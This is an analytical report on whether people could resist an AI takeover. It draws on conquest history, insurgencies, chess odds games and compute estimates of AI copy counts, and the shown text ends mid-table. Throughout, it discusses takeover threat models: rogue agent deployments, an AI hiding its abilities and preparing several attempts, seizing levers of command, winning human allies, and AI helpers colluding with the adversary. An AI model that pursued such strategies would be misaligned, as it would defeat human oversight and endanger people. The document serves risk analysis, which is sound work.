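# Could humans resist a far more capable AI? What wars between unequal sides can and cannot show

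## The question, the adversary and the terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. Most writers on the subject ask whether AI systems would attempt a takeover and how engineers could prevent one. A smaller group asks whether people could resist if an AI far more capable than any person did attempt one. No such conflict has happened, so writers on both sides of that question turn to the closest precedent, wars between very unequal opponents.

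Those wars support opposite intuitions. In the sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each set out with a few hundred Spaniards and helped to topple the Aztec and Inca empires, which had millions of subjects. Yet the United States pulled its troops out of Vietnam in 1973 without winning, and the Soviet Union and later the United States left Afghanistan in much the same way. People who think of Mexico and Peru will find it easy to believe that a small, clever intruder could take over the world, while those who think of Vietnam and Afghanistan will doubt that any power, however advanced, can hold down a population that keeps fighting.

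### Words from the study of war

An asymmetric conflict is a war in which one side has far more material power than the other. One standard dataset uses a threshold of five to one, which the Soviet war in Afghanistan easily meets. An insurgency is a long violent struggle by a non-state group against the authority that governs or occupies its territory, such as the one Malayan communists began against British rule in 1948. The incumbent is the government or occupying power that an insurgency fights, such as the British colonial administration in Malaya. Guerrilla warfare means fighting in small mobile groups that avoid open battle and try to exhaust the enemy's will. Its name, which means "little war", comes from the Spanish bands who ambushed Napoleon's columns after 1808.

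Asymmetry, insurgency and guerrilla warfare are different things, though people often treat the words as near-synonyms. Asymmetry is a ratio between the two sides, insurgency is a kind of struggle, and guerrilla warfare is a way of fighting that regular armies can also adopt, as the Boer republics did against Britain in 1900. Cortés was badly outnumbered, but he was not an insurgent. He had come to take a country from its rulers and had to defeat them to do it, whereas an insurgent can sometimes win just by surviving until the incumbent gives up.

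### Capability and resources

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of strength. Capability is skill at planning, inventing, persuading and acting. Resources are what a side already holds: people, weapons, factories, energy, money and land. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, uses "intelligence" in roughly the same sense as capability, to mean any trait that goes into making effective decisions. It gives the example that humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the two species were equal in number, although a chimpanzee is stronger than a person.

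The example keeps numbers equal so that any advantage has to come from capability. The test is slightly imperfect because the humans would arrive with rifles and vehicles, which are resources. Earlier humans used their intelligence to produce these, but it took thousands of years. An AI could also use its capability to gain resources, given time and something to work with, and how fast it could do so is one of the most disputed questions.

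Strength in resources and strength in capability are separate, so "weak" can mean two things. Cortés was weak in resources, with few men and a long way from home. Anyone who credits his success to skill, technology or cunning is saying that he was strong in capability. The Afghan fighters who outlasted two superpowers were weak in a different way. Their opponents had better weapons, better surveillance and far more money, but the Afghans lived in the country and could wait. Both cases can be described as wins for the weaker side, but the AI corresponds to the weaker side in the first and the stronger side in the second. An AI that had just escaped its developers would hold almost nothing, so its position would resemble that of Cortés. People resisting an AI that already ran the factories and the armies would be in a position like the Afghans'. A single conflict could begin like the first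 case and become like the second.

This also limits what statistics of past wars can settle. A five-to-one ratio of material power measures only resources, and by that measure the newly escaped AI would be the weaker party by a huge margin. The rate at which materially weaker sides win therefore can't be used as the rate at which less capable sides win without a further argument.

### Three kinds of adversary

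AISafety.info sorts AI systems by their power relative to people. A weak one might obey, one of about equal power might trade, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. What the AI still needs from people matters just as much to whether they could resist it. The rest of this report uses three categories that combine both factors. Their names are working labels coined for this comparison, though each is based on terms that others use.

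The weakest adversary is a group of rogue agents, meaning AI programs that act outside human control and are spread across computers that people own and maintain. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June of that year, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Starting one is much easier than keeping it alive once people are looking for it, and people can unplug the hardware it runs on if they know which machines those are.

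The middle adversary is an AI workforce, meaning very many copies of expert-level or better AI that still rely on human industry and labour. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, because AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against them. The category has no upper limit on intelligence, so it includes an AI that outthinks every living physicist but needs people to mine its copper and repair its power lines.

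The strongest adversary is a self-sufficient superintelligence, an AI far above human ability that has its own factories, energy and machines and needs no people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building such systems, defines superintelligence in *The Problem* (2024) as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed the milestone of an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The test is to imagine that a plague kills everyone. The AI population is self-sufficient if the machines would keep the power stations running, repair what broke, and dig up quartz and turn it into new chips.

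Superintelligence and self-sufficiency need not arrive together. A very clever AI might depend on human electricians for years, and a fairly ordinary one might in principle inherit an economy that already ran without human workers. Self-sufficiency is also a matter of degree, with no sharp line between an AI workforce and a self-sufficient superintelligence. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, and wanted researchers to track how that number falls. An AI that needed only a thousand people would be close to self-sufficient.

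### Where AI stands in late 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "time horizon" measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can run unattended. The estimates are noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a computer, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's researchers found that agents do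 worse on messier work. A struggle against people who hide, lie and change their plans would be extremely messy, so the horizon is at best indirect evidence of how an AI would do in one. It is most relevant to rogue agents, whose early moves would be mostly software and security work.

Physical industry still depends on people. The International Federation of Robotics, in *New World Robotics Data* (2026), counted a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. That comes to 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea, the most automated country, has about one for every nine. Most of these robots repeat a narrow set of movements at a fixed station, and people bring them parts and repair them.

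Humanoid robots, which might one day do those remaining jobs, are still very few, but their number is growing quickly. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that makers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The market research firm IDC estimates that about 70 per cent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. Each of the established workplace deployments that Sellers describes covers one task in one controlled area. One of the larger plans would put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed (*GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The robots are still unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, though they are improving. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026)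 reports the robot maker Figure's claim that its humanoids completed 56 per cent of household-task trials in 30 homes new to them, against 9 per cent for a model trained without its data on human behaviour.

Forecasts differ widely. IDC expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to pass 750,000 by 2030, while the IFR, many of whose members build conventional robots, rules out mass adoption of general-purpose humanoid helpers in the near or medium term. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, with a median guess of fifty years and some chance that it never happens.

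Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects the software more than the hardware, and if that is right, existing robots should improve as fast as software does. Lee points to hands that lack a human sense of touch, motors that wear out, and the ten or twenty years it would take to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. Factory statistics so far fit Lee's view better, but they provide little evidence about another route that Cotra takes seriously, in which a superintelligence skips humanoid robots and directs laboratory work towards small, partly biological machines that replicate themselves.

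Rogue agents are already a concern. An AI workforce is partly here, since the copies exist but do not yet match experts in every field. A self-sufficient superintelligence does not exist, and informed people's estimates of when one will arrive range from a few years from now to never.

### Three outcomes

"Could humans resist?" also combines several questions. Survival means some people live on, perhaps in hiding or because the AI has no reason to kill them. Continued resistance means organised opposition goes on. Regained control means people again decide their own future. This division is also provisional.

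Lithuania after the Second World War shows that a people can survive and regain control of their country even after their armed resistance fails. Partisans fought Soviet rule from 1944 until the early 1950s, when Soviet forces crushed them. The Lithuanian people survived. Some four decades later, in 1990 and 1991, they regained control without a guerrilla war, while the Soviet Union was breaking up for reasons that had little to do with the partisans.

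Writers on AI often answer a claim about one of these outcomes with evidence about another. MIRI makes a claim about survival when it describes human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with present methods. Some reply with the Vietnamese victory, but that is an example of regained control, in a war where the stronger side was not trying to kill everyone. Someone who replies that a few people would surely hold out in remote places may be right about survival without showing anything about the other two outcomes.

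### Positions and points of dispute

Four positions recur in the debate. People who make the conquest argument say that small forces have taken large empires before, and that an AI could do the same. Those who make the capability argument rely less on history and say that a much smarter opponent would find a way to win whatever the numbers. Supporters of the resistance argument reply that weaker sides have won many wars, and supporters of the survival argument reply that killing everyone would be very difficult. Some critics reject all comparisons with past wars because they think no historical case is close enough to teach anything. Evidence can at least narrow four disputes that underlie these positions. People disagree about whether fighters can wear down a stronger side that does not hold back, and whether they could stay hidden, in cities and among civilians, from an enemy with an AI's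 powers of surveillance. They also disagree about whether the AI would need human labour, and so have a reason to bargain, and whether humans would notice the danger in time, act together and find anyone to help them.

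## The conquest argument: how small forces took large empires

The best-known version of the conquest argument comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote it while working at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) responds to a view he had heard from other AI researchers, that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. If that were true, an AI would have to start out as strong as a great power to take over, or grow faster than everyone else for a long time.

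Kokotajlo thinks history refutes this view. He argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows very little about the place, is bitterly divided, and has only somewhat better technology and cunning than its enemies. He concludes only that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people suppose. He also admitted that he was no historian and had not studied his three cases in detail.

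### Mexico

Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He marched towards Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Mexica, who dominated the Aztec empire. The city had more than 200,000 inhabitants. He fought some peoples along the way and allied with others. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him for some months.

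In 1520 Cortés had to hurry back to the coast, where he defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and took the survivors into his army. While he was away, his men massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city rose up. The Spaniards fought their way out by night with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had never managed to conquer, which Kokotajlo wrongly describes as a city on the edge of rebellion.

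The army that attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521 was very different from the one that had landed. Kokotajlo estimates that it had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, with 16 cannon and 13 boats, and faced 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. On those figures, roughly one attacker in a hundred was a Spaniard, and the two sides were similar in size.

For this reason many historians no longer ask how so few men beat so many. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the conquests and calls that question misleading. One of the books, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of the city as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples, in which the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found the Spaniards useful. Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* was influential in the field,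 now regrets having written of "native allies", since local leaders often forged the alliances themselves. Huber and Schwaller (2025), in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma*, object even to the name "Spanish-Aztec War" because it leaves out the Tlaxcalans, whose contribution they consider decisive.

The story also overstates some of the daring. Kokotajlo repeats the tale that Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. But the historian John Schwaller says in the University of Kansas' *'Conquest of Mexico' chronicles complex history of Spanish contact with New World* (2025) that after two years in tropical water, the hulls would have lasted perhaps another eight months, so the Spaniards ran the ships aground, stripped out the sails, rope and metal, and burned the timber.

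### Peru

Pizarro's story supports the conquest argument better. He reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as the emperor Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Atahualpa agreed to meet him at Cajamarca and came with a large, mostly unarmed retinue. The Spaniards ambushed it, killed the attendants and captured him. No native army helped them, and Atahualpa's troops, camped nearby, held back, probably because they were in shock and feared getting him killed.

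For months Pizarro gave orders to the empire through his prisoner. Pizarro then killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. The economist James Miller applies this to AI in *Precedents for the unprecedented* (2026), arguing that an intruder need only capture a few levers of power, because the chain of command that holds a large society together will then work for whoever controls it. The Inca state was unusually vulnerable to this because so much depended on one man.

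Conquering the rest of the country took much longer. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. Wiener, introducing an interview about *The Last Days of the Incas*, describes a 36-year guerrilla war after the fall of the capital, and the last Inca stronghold survived until 1572. The 168 Spaniards had captured the emperor by surprise, but they needed Andean help to take the empire. Andean soldiers fought in the various Spanish armies throughout the conquest, and Dyck notes that thousands of Cañari warriors, from what is now Ecuador, marched with just one of Pizarro's captains.

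### The Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque matters to the argument because neither plague nor civil war helped him, in Kokotajlo's telling, and because his enemies had gunpowder, sometimes more than he did. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511.

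Kokotajlo is wrong that Afonso completed the plan by 1513. Afonso's assault that year on Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, failed, and he never took the city. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. He also had local help, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. A Hindu privateer named Timoji urged him to attack Goa and joined in, and foreign merchants with grievances against the sultan helped him at Malacca.

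Afonso also took ports rather than empires. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that European expansion before the Industrial Revolution owed little to military innovation, because the large armies and new tactics that were changing war in Europe hardly appeared overseas. In his account, Europeans succeeded because they found local support and, above all, because they deferred to the powerful states they met. On this reading, Afonso's career is evidence that a small newcomer can gain a profitable foothold among powerful states by not threatening what they care about most. An AI might well gain a similar foothold, but it would still be a long way from taking over.

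### Horses, steel and ships

Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards had a real but modest technological edge. Their enemies could kill men in armour, and gunpowder ran short. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, so something besides equipment must have mattered.

Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, gives technology far more weight. She counts ships, navigation, printing, horses and steel as well as guns, and thinks that together they were enough to ensure a Spanish victory. In her account, the Mexica saw the technological gap at once and responded shrewdly. The familiar story that they took Cortés for a returning god does not appear in his letters and took shape decades later. If Townsend is right, the Spanish had a large advantage, so Mexico is a poor example of a slight edge beating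 great numbers.

She and Sharman disagree less than they seem to, because he writes mostly about the whole world and she mostly about one country. Horses and steel gave an enormous advantage in places that had neither, but very little in Asia, where armies had both.

Kokotajlo later tested his own views in a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, by writing down what he expected to find and then reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history, evidently William Prescott's. Afterwards he ranked horses first, then armour, steel weapons and guns. He added the small warships that a Spanish shipwright built for the lake around Tenochtitlan, which he thought might have been indispensable. The exercise was a good one, but the book was an awkward choice, because the historians in Dyck's review are trying to get away from Prescott's heroic picture of the conquistadors. Prescott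 is a better guide to what cavalry did in battle than to how much the Tlaxcalans mattered.

### Smallpox

The strongest criticism in the comments under the original post concerned disease. Smallpox was new to the Americas, and the people there had no immunity. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, a reference article, takes the common view that the epidemic left the Aztecs unable to defend themselves. Matthew Barnett, one of the commenters, argued that smallpox, not Spanish skill, had destroyed both American empires, and that the lesson for AI was therefore about engineered pandemics. He pointed out that people in most of Africa had immunity to Old World diseases, and that Europeans failed to conquer those areas until the late nineteenth century.

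Kokotajlo partly conceded by adding a caveat to the post that his claim held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and said he had been right the first time.

Kokotajlo had some good reasons to think Cortés might have won without smallpox. The disease reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had captured Moctezuma and won over the Tlaxcalans, and it killed Tlaxcalans too. In the follow-up post, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the epidemic at more than 10 per cent and possibly more than half. He told Barnett that even if disease had cut the defenders' strength by nine-tenths, this would only mean that Cortés's force could beat an enemy 1,000 times its size rather than 10,000 times, which is still remarkable. Another reader identified their main disagreement. Kokotajlo assumed that a society that loses 90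 per cent of its people loses about 90 per cent of its power, while Barnett thought it would lose nearly all of it, because nobody would be left to give orders or obey them.

The arithmetic is flawed for a different reason. It compares the Spaniards alone with the whole population of an empire, even though native armies fought alongside them. Once those armies are counted, there is no 1,000-to-one ratio to explain.

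Withdrawing the caveat altogether also went too far. The siege of Tenochtitlan came after the epidemic, which had killed Moctezuma's successor within months of his taking power. In Peru an epidemic, probably smallpox, seems to have killed the previous emperor and his heir, and so caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo also made a better defence, that civil wars, revolts and contested successions are common even without a plague. An AI could wait for one.

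### Allies, experience and deceit

The conquerors had local allies in all three cases, but they were divided as well. Cortés was defying his superiors, and Pizarro's men fought each other in a civil war while conquering Peru. Kokotajlo saw a puzzle in why no local ruler played one band of Spaniards off against another.

His readers offered several answers. A few hundred foreigners in a strange country had strong reasons to stick together when it mattered, and in Mexico nearly all talk between the sides passed through one interpreter, Malintzin, which made private approaches difficult. One commenter suggested that the Tlaxcalans were exploiting the Spaniards just as much, but lost the power struggle after the victory. The later record partly supports this. In 1584 a Tlaxcalan delegation travelled to Spain, and one of its nobles obtained a coat of arms and other privileges for himself and his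 city. The Spaniards' allies could fare better than their enemies, but they now had to ask a foreign king for favours.

Kokotajlo himself attributes the conquests mainly to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent generations seizing ports along the African coast. Pizarro consulted Cortés before he set out. The Incas, as far as Kokotajlo could find, had heard nothing about the conquest of Mexico. They let a band of armed strangers past their forts, and their emperor walked into an ambush much like the trap that had caught Moctezuma.

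This explanation is persuasive for Peru but fits Mexico less well. Kokotajlo had predicted that the Aztecs lacked diplomatic cunning, but after his reading he marked that prediction "unclear". Aztec scouts had watched Cortés closely from the moment he arrived.

No AI has experience of conquering the world. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might make up for lacking the experience Pizarro had, but the conquests provide no evidence for this, since the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they defeated. Modern governments also know about Cortés's conquest, as Atahualpa did not, but any AI they face will know about it too.

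### Conquests that failed

The conquistadors failed more often than Kokotajlo allowed when he wrote that they did not have many failures to set against their few successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the coast in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to seize the north of the Inca empire, but he lost much of his expedition in the snow of the Andes and found that rival Spaniards had got there first. The Portuguese and the Habsburgs committed many men and much money to North Africa for little return, and in 1698 the Omanis took the Portuguese fortress at Mombasa, as the Asian Review of Books notes in its review of *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman's later book.

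The most instructive failed conquest was in Chile. Pedro de Valdivia, one of Pizarro's officers, founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south into Mapuche country, where the Mapuche killed him in 1553. Their commander, Lautaro, had worked with Valdivia's horses as a captive and knew how the Spaniards fought. The Mapuche killed another governor in 1598 and drove the Spaniards out of seven towns south of the Biobío river over the next few years. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641. The Mapuche kept their independence until the Chilean state overcame them in the 1880s.

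The invaders of Chile were the same people who had taken Peru, and they again had horses, steel, germs and native auxiliaries. But the Mapuche had no emperor to kidnap and no capital whose fall would end the war. They lived in small communities that chose war leaders when they needed them, so a defeat or betrayal in one valley did not oblige the next to surrender. Division can therefore protect defenders when each group will keep fighting alone, though it is dangerous when factions will join the invader against each other.

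Ethiopia escaped conquest in nearly the opposite way. When Italy claimed the country as a protectorate, the emperor Menelik II spent years buying rifles and artillery abroad, some of it from Italy itself. The Italians expected his regional lords to desert him, but most marched with him. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, an army of perhaps 100,000, largely armed with modern rifles, destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year. In 1935 Italy invaded again, with aircraft and poison gas, and took the Ethiopian capital in seven months.

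### Could people turn AI against an AI?

Adopting the attacker's technology was central to both successes. Mapuche warriors became expert horsemen within a few decades, and Menelik's soldiers met the Italians with weapons of the same generation. The Incas and the Mexica also tried to adapt but ran out of time. R. Alan Covey, another historian in Dyck's review, describes Incas who captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. The Mexica learned quickly from their defeats, but in Kokotajlo's reading they never mastered the massed pikes that might have stopped Spanish cavalry. Their city fell only two years after the Spanish landed.

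People facing an AI would begin in a better position than any of these defenders, because they build the technology themselves and own the computers that rogue agents would be using. But they would also face two difficulties that have no good parallel in the sixteenth century. First, if an AI could improve its methods within weeks, people might spend the whole conflict learning to counter weapons it no longer used. Second, AI systems on the human side, unlike captured horses, might not serve their owners reliably, since they might share the adversary's aims or even be copies of it.

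### What an AI would need from its allies

Kokotajlo imagines humans fighting each other rather than robots fighting humanity. In his scenario, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in control. *Cortes, AI risk, and the dynamics of competing conquerors* takes this further and suggests that an AI unsure of its superiority would have more reason both to court people and to terrorise them than one that could win easily.

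The conquest argument holds up best against the historians' work on the role of local allies. A population of eight billion does not by itself make humans safe. If governments, companies or armed factions each see a new AI as a way to beat a rival, they may give it the resources it lacks, as the Tlaxcalans did for Cortés, and find out too late what they have helped into power. Rogue agents and even an AI workforce would depend on such help, so people could still stop them by refusing it.

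The conquests do not support the stronger claim that a few clever intruders can overpower a whole society by themselves. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all relied on local people to fight, carry and interpret for them. A self-sufficient superintelligence might not need such help, but no conquistador had that advantage, so the argument that it would win would have to rest on what it could do, not on the conquests.

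## The capability argument: why a smarter opponent might win whatever the numbers

Supporters of the capability argument say that a much better planner will find ways to win that its opponents have never considered, so nobody can predict the result by counting soldiers and factories. The argument does not depend on historical precedent.

### A winner whose moves nobody can predict

An ordinary chess player facing Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, can be almost certain of losing without knowing how. As AISafety.info explains, anyone who could reliably predict Carlsen's moves would already play as well as he does. Similarly, people facing a superintelligence might have good reason to expect defeat without being able to describe how it would happen, just as chimpanzees could not have described a rifle. On this view, it is a mistake to ask for a detailed takeover plan and dismiss the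 danger if the plan has holes, because a superintelligence would come up with a better one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, rely on this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people would lose to an AI that was more competent in general, just as they lose at chess to Stockfish, a free program. Yudkowsky has also used the example of sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. Craftsmen might be able to build it, but the cold air would surprise them, because the machine uses a relation between pressure and temperature that they don't know about. Unlike chess players, who know all the rules and see every move, the craftsmen don't know all the rules of the world they live in.

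MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines will at some point make better moves than people. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, fitting about 190 years of thinking into a week. It expects them to win because they would have better technology, just as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. It also expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities and prepare several attempts at once, since only one has to succeed. Preparing several attempts would help less if a failed one alerted people to the others.

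Chess players are confident that Carlsen will win because they have seen him win so often, but there is no record of AI takeovers to support similar confidence. The comparison with him shows that people should take little comfort from being unable to imagine their defeat, but it does not show that defeat is likely. A review in Lawfare lists whether a hostile AI would succeed among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

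### Is there room for much better strategies?

According to AISafety.info, the capability argument only matters if the space of strategies is large and complex, with room to find surprisingly effective ones. At noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence could do no better than draw with a careful child.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace uses "headroom" to mean the room for improvement over human performance, which varies from task to task. Forks, for example, can hardly be improved. Weather is chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster probably couldn't see much further ahead. There should be more headroom where people are limited by thinking time, or where their methods are clumsy, as they were in arithmetic before calculators. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall but doesn't think this is obvious.

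Forecasting offers a partial test, because planning requires predicting what each step will lead to. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, but these results can't show how much further it will improve.

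Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes rough guesses about how accurate forecasting can get. Suppose skilled forecasters give an event a 50 per cent chance, and it will in fact happen. The estimates imply that the best possible AI would on average give it between 54 and 62 per cent. That advantage is valuable, but it falls far short of knowing the future. A casino gets rich on a smaller edge, but only because it can place thousands of bets and survive losing nearly half of them. If people caught an AI after its first failed attempt, it might not get another chance.

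Business strategy may leave more room to outperform humans. The University of Michigan paper *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest to predict which of two ventures would raise more money. The best human results were about three correct comparisons out of five, while the best AI model got nearly four.

In all these tests, people wrote the questions and the AI chose among the answers. The capability argument depends more on the AI finding options that nobody had listed. The clearest evidence that such options exist comes from mathematics, where AI systems now solve important open problems. De Neufville (2026) notes this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* when explaining why he changed his mind about AI forecasters. But most plans for beating an army would need some testing in the world, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without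 building anything.

### Chess without a rook

Chess also allows a direct test of skill against resources, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing, known as giving odds. Volunteers have built versions of the free chess engine Leela Chess Zero that specialise in playing at odds. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 31 games in which the engine started without a rook. Its opponents played for cash prizes and had an average rating of 2166, typical of a very strong amateur. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine played at blitz speed in up to a dozen games at once. The engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Kaufman found that nobody beat it with a move accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. He estimates from these games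 that a person needs a rating of about 2400 (an international master) to have an even chance against the engine when it starts without a rook, and about 2600 (a strong grandmaster) when it starts without a knight.

More time to think helps the weaker player a lot. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the engine started a rook down and still won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman estimates that strong players who start a rook ahead play about 600 rating points better in slow chess than in blitz, roughly the gap between a good club player and a grandmaster. If people could slow a conflict down, they might make up for some of their disadvantage in skill, so an AI would have a reason to act quickly.

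Practice makes a difference too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried and failed. The winner, Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, lost more games than he won on his first day but finished 20 to 14 ahead. He said it helped that he had played many very fast games against the version that gives up its queen for nothing. In a war against an AI, people might not have the chance to practice or to recover from early losses.

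These results are impressive, but the handicaps are smaller than they look. By the standard values taught to beginners, each side starts with 39 points of material, not counting the king. A player without a rook still has 34, and one without a queen has 30. At odds of five to one, the usual threshold for an asymmetric conflict, the weaker side would have about eight points, or a king and eight pawns, and no engine would beat a competent club player with that. Kaufman warns that the standard values are misleading at the start of a game, so these figures are rough. They suggest that a much more skilled side can make up for losing an eighth or even a quarter of its material, but not that it can win whatever the numbers.

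The engine's training helps explain why it does so well. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, which gives it little help in choosing a move when it is a rook down and every move loses against perfect play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains that the odds versions trained against neural networks that imitate human players. They got good at reaching positions in which people make mistakes. An AI planning a takeover would also need to know how people make mistakes. It could learn a great deal from what people have written, but it could not practise on millions of human societies first.

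Chess differs from war in other ways, and they don't all favour the same side. Both chess players see the whole board, while in a war each side can hide things from the other. An engine that starts a rook down can gain new pieces only by promoting pawns, whereas an AI in a war might earn money to buy more resources. But humans might be able to switch the AI off, which Xiong was not allowed to do to the engine.

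### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 version of the argument avoids most of these doubts because it doesn't assume that the AI is cleverer than people. He asks readers of Cold Takes to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet. He thinks that would be alarming, and that a similar number of AIs with human-level skills should be just as alarming.

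An AI could have many copies because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky used a framework by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing human-level AI would take, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that such a system might arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run some 300 million copies for one year, a number equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each.

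Readers asked what would happen if the developer had spent its whole budget on training. Someone replied in the comments that a company that had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise the same amount again once the project had worked.

People could also unplug the computers. Karnofsky admits that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find some human allies and a safe place to operate. He also assumes that the AIs would work together against people. One reader questioned this, since powerful AIs with slightly different goals might fight each other instead. If they did, it would be wrong to count them all on one side.

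### The same sum with current inputs

The figure of 300 million is out of date, because the large language models built since then have a very different ratio of computing power used in training to computing power used in running. A new estimate can start with a model that has N parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learns from D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, running the model takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N per token, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N on top of the 2N for running the model. The whole training run therefore takes about 6ND operations. Dividing this by 2N gives 3D, so the computing power used for training could later produce about three times as many tokens as the model learned from,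 regardless of the model's size.

Assume that D is 20 trillion, that one AI "worker" produces 10 tokens a second without stopping, and that such a worker could do an expert's job. The compute used for training could then generate 60 trillion tokens. A worker produces about 316 million tokens a year, so this amounts to about 190,000 worker-years, less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's total.

| Change to the example | Worker-years |
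|---|---|
| None | 190,000 |
| Training on 100 trillion tokens | 950,000 |
| Each worker produces 100 tokens a second | 19,000 |
| Each task takes ten attempts | 19,000 |
| Ten times as much computing as the training run used | 1.9 million |

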